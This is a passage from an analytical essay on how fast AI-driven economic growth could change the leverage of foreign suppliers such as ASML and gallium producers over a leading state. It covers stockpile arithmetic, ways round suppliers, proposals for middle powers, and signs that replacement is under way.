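years. When the economy doubles every year, g is 0.69. One year's stock then lasts about nine months, three years' stock lasts about 1.6 years, and even ten years' stock lasts only three. The table shows how large a stock the leader would need to cover different replacement times, measured in years of initial use.

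| Replacement time | No growth | Use doubles every five years | Use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 5 years | 5 | 7.2 | 45 |
| 10 years | 10 | 22 | About 1,500 |

The United States, for example, uses about 19 tonnes of gallium a year. If use doubled every year, meeting demand during a two-year replacement would take about 82 tonnes, worth roughly $50 million at 2025 import prices. A five-year replacement would take about 850 tonnes, nearly a year of world production, and the leader could hardly buy that much without anyone noticing.

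The middle column is probably closer to the early years of automation, since Binder expects electricity output to take four to five years to double for the first time. The leader could also ration the missing input to essential uses. If those make up a fifth of normal use, one year's stock lasts five years if essential use stays constant, or 2.2 years if it doubles every year. The stock lasts just as long without rationing if domestic plants already supply four-fifths of the input and grow in step with demand, so partial replacement can remove much of a supplier's leverage.

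Some inputs are hard to stockpile. Photoresist usually keeps for less than about a year. Lithography machines last much longer, but a leading state that wanted to double its chip output every year would have to buy most of its future machines in advance, and ASML could not build them fast enough.

### Ways round the supplier

The leader might not have to replace the input. It could buy the supplier, pay it to build plants on the leader's territory, as TSMC is doing in Arizona, or force it to keep selling. Forethought suggests that a leader with more than half of world output could also bargain. Its suppliers would know that it could keep growing after a break in trade, so they might accept terms that avoided the break but still let the leader outgrow them. This would work best on suppliers whose products the leader could replace fairly soon. ASML would have less reason to accept, because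 its products would take longer to replace.

If the leading state hid its work on replacements, foreign suppliers would have less time to respond. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once AI systems do the research, because no people would know the important secrets. A new mirror design or glass recipe could stay secret that way. The factory, its equipment deliveries and its electricity use would be harder to hide, and the state would also have to keep its own contractors quiet.

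A replacement also has to cover every step that a supplier could block. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers rely on the same foundry. A leading state that built ten domestic fabs would still depend on ASML if all ten used ASML's machines.

### Why suppliers might stay strong

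Fast growth makes losing a foreign input more damaging until the leading state can make its own, as in the earlier worked example. If the state builds data centres and fabs faster than it learns to make lithography machines, ASML gains more leverage over it.

Suppliers can automate as well. Forethought expects American AI companies to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. For example, AI might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots there. Washington could ban such sales, but a ban would cost American AI companies much of their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still become the dominant industrial power. A supplier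 that used AI to improve its products would also be harder to replace, because the leader's first copy might already be out of date.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, argues that control of the inputs to a general-purpose technology is a durable form of power and tends to entrench itself. How long that power lasts must depend on the input. Control of EUV machines could plausibly last five to ten years even against a leader with very capable AI, while control of gallium might last only until idle refineries elsewhere restarted.

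Suppliers may also find it hard to act early. An embargo costs them sales from the first day, while much of the benefit goes to other countries that fear the leader, so each supplier would prefer that another go first. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models the outcome of economic coercion as depending on political pressure from lost export markets as well as from shortages. A small country would face that pressure quickly if its best-known firm lost its main customers.

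### What suppliers could ask for

Suppliers could trade their leverage for lasting guarantees while they still have it. Tom Davidson proposed such a plan in Forethought's newsletter in 2026 for "middle powers", by which he mainly means liberal democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He thinks they should insist on the same commercial access to the best American AI as US companies have, and offer to host data centres in return. He also thinks they should build factories, robots and batteries, and be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington refuses them access.

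Later, middle powers might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal. Finally, they would demand that American superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) be built to refuse to crush them. Davidson wants middle powers to start pressing for this now, because their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

Hosting data centres is the most practical of these ideas. The threat to turn to China is harder to believe after the ASML case, in which the Netherlands could not even protect existing sales to China. The kill switch directly addresses Powell's problem, since it could still restrain the leader after it no longer needed foreign chips. But it would work only if the leader could neither remove it nor build enough data centres beyond its reach. Davidson admits that a binding superintelligence might require the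 United States to hand political and military power to AI permanently, which could seem insane to Americans, and that other countries would find the arrangement very hard to verify.

Anton Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, advises countries to specialise in whatever will stay scarce when AI is abundant. He suggests three kinds of scarce goods:

- Parts of the chip supply chain, such as ASML's machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chips.
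- Physical production, including the manufacturing skills of Germany, Italy and Japan and the biotech industry in India.
- Services that do not get cheaper as other industries become more efficient, such as tourism, healthcare and craft work.

Tourism could bring in a good income but would give a country little leverage, because a leading state could do without foreign holidays for years. Leicht does not expect any of these positions to be permanent. In an interview with Reed (2026), he says that owning a bottleneck creates some mutual dependence, but according to the interview's summary, the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to rebuild its own industry and cut the supplier out. Leicht therefore sees a bottleneck mainly as a way to earn money and gain time for the next move. He thinks allied countries could fully protect themselves only by building their own frontier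 AI, which would cost about $500 billion over four years and require American chips. He thinks they probably won't build it.

### Signs that replacement is under way

To act in time, suppliers would have to notice that the leader was replacing them, but most of the visible signs also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | What it could mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Large equipment orders | New plants may open within a year or two | Rising demand, or a rush to buy before new tariffs or controls |
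| Pilot lines | Engineers are learning the real process | Research that never leads to mass production |
| Imports well above current use | The leader is preparing to outlast a cut-off | Fear of a different supplier, or a bet on higher prices |
| Long-term power contracts | Refineries, smelters or fabs are coming | AI data centres |

ASML's sales to China show how ambiguous equipment orders can be. Dylan reports that China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023, as new Dutch controls approached. Chinese firms were probably stocking up, but ASML said at the time that it was also filling older Chinese orders that it couldn't deliver earlier, while other customers took most of its machines. Similarly, a copper exporter might have interpreted the 2025 surge in American copper imports as preparation for a conflict, although tariffs were the more likely cause.

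Purchases that make no commercial sense are better evidence. For example, a government might sign a ten-year contract for domestic material at several times the world price. Customers' tests are especially informative because they come late on the critical path. If American chipmakers spent months testing a domestic glass cloth that cost more than Nittobo's, they would probably be planning to use it.

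Suppliers could overestimate or underestimate how close a leader is to replacing their products. A leader might announce a prototype to make its suppliers' threats look pointless, as Ahn suspects Chinese firms have done with EUV light sources. It might also do most of the design work on computers and order only general-purpose machine tools, so that nothing looked unusual until construction began. A supplier that mistook a precautionary stockpile for a plan to coerce it might restrict sales, which would give the leader a much stronger reason to build the plant. But waiting until the domestic product had passed its tests would leave the supplier with little leverage.
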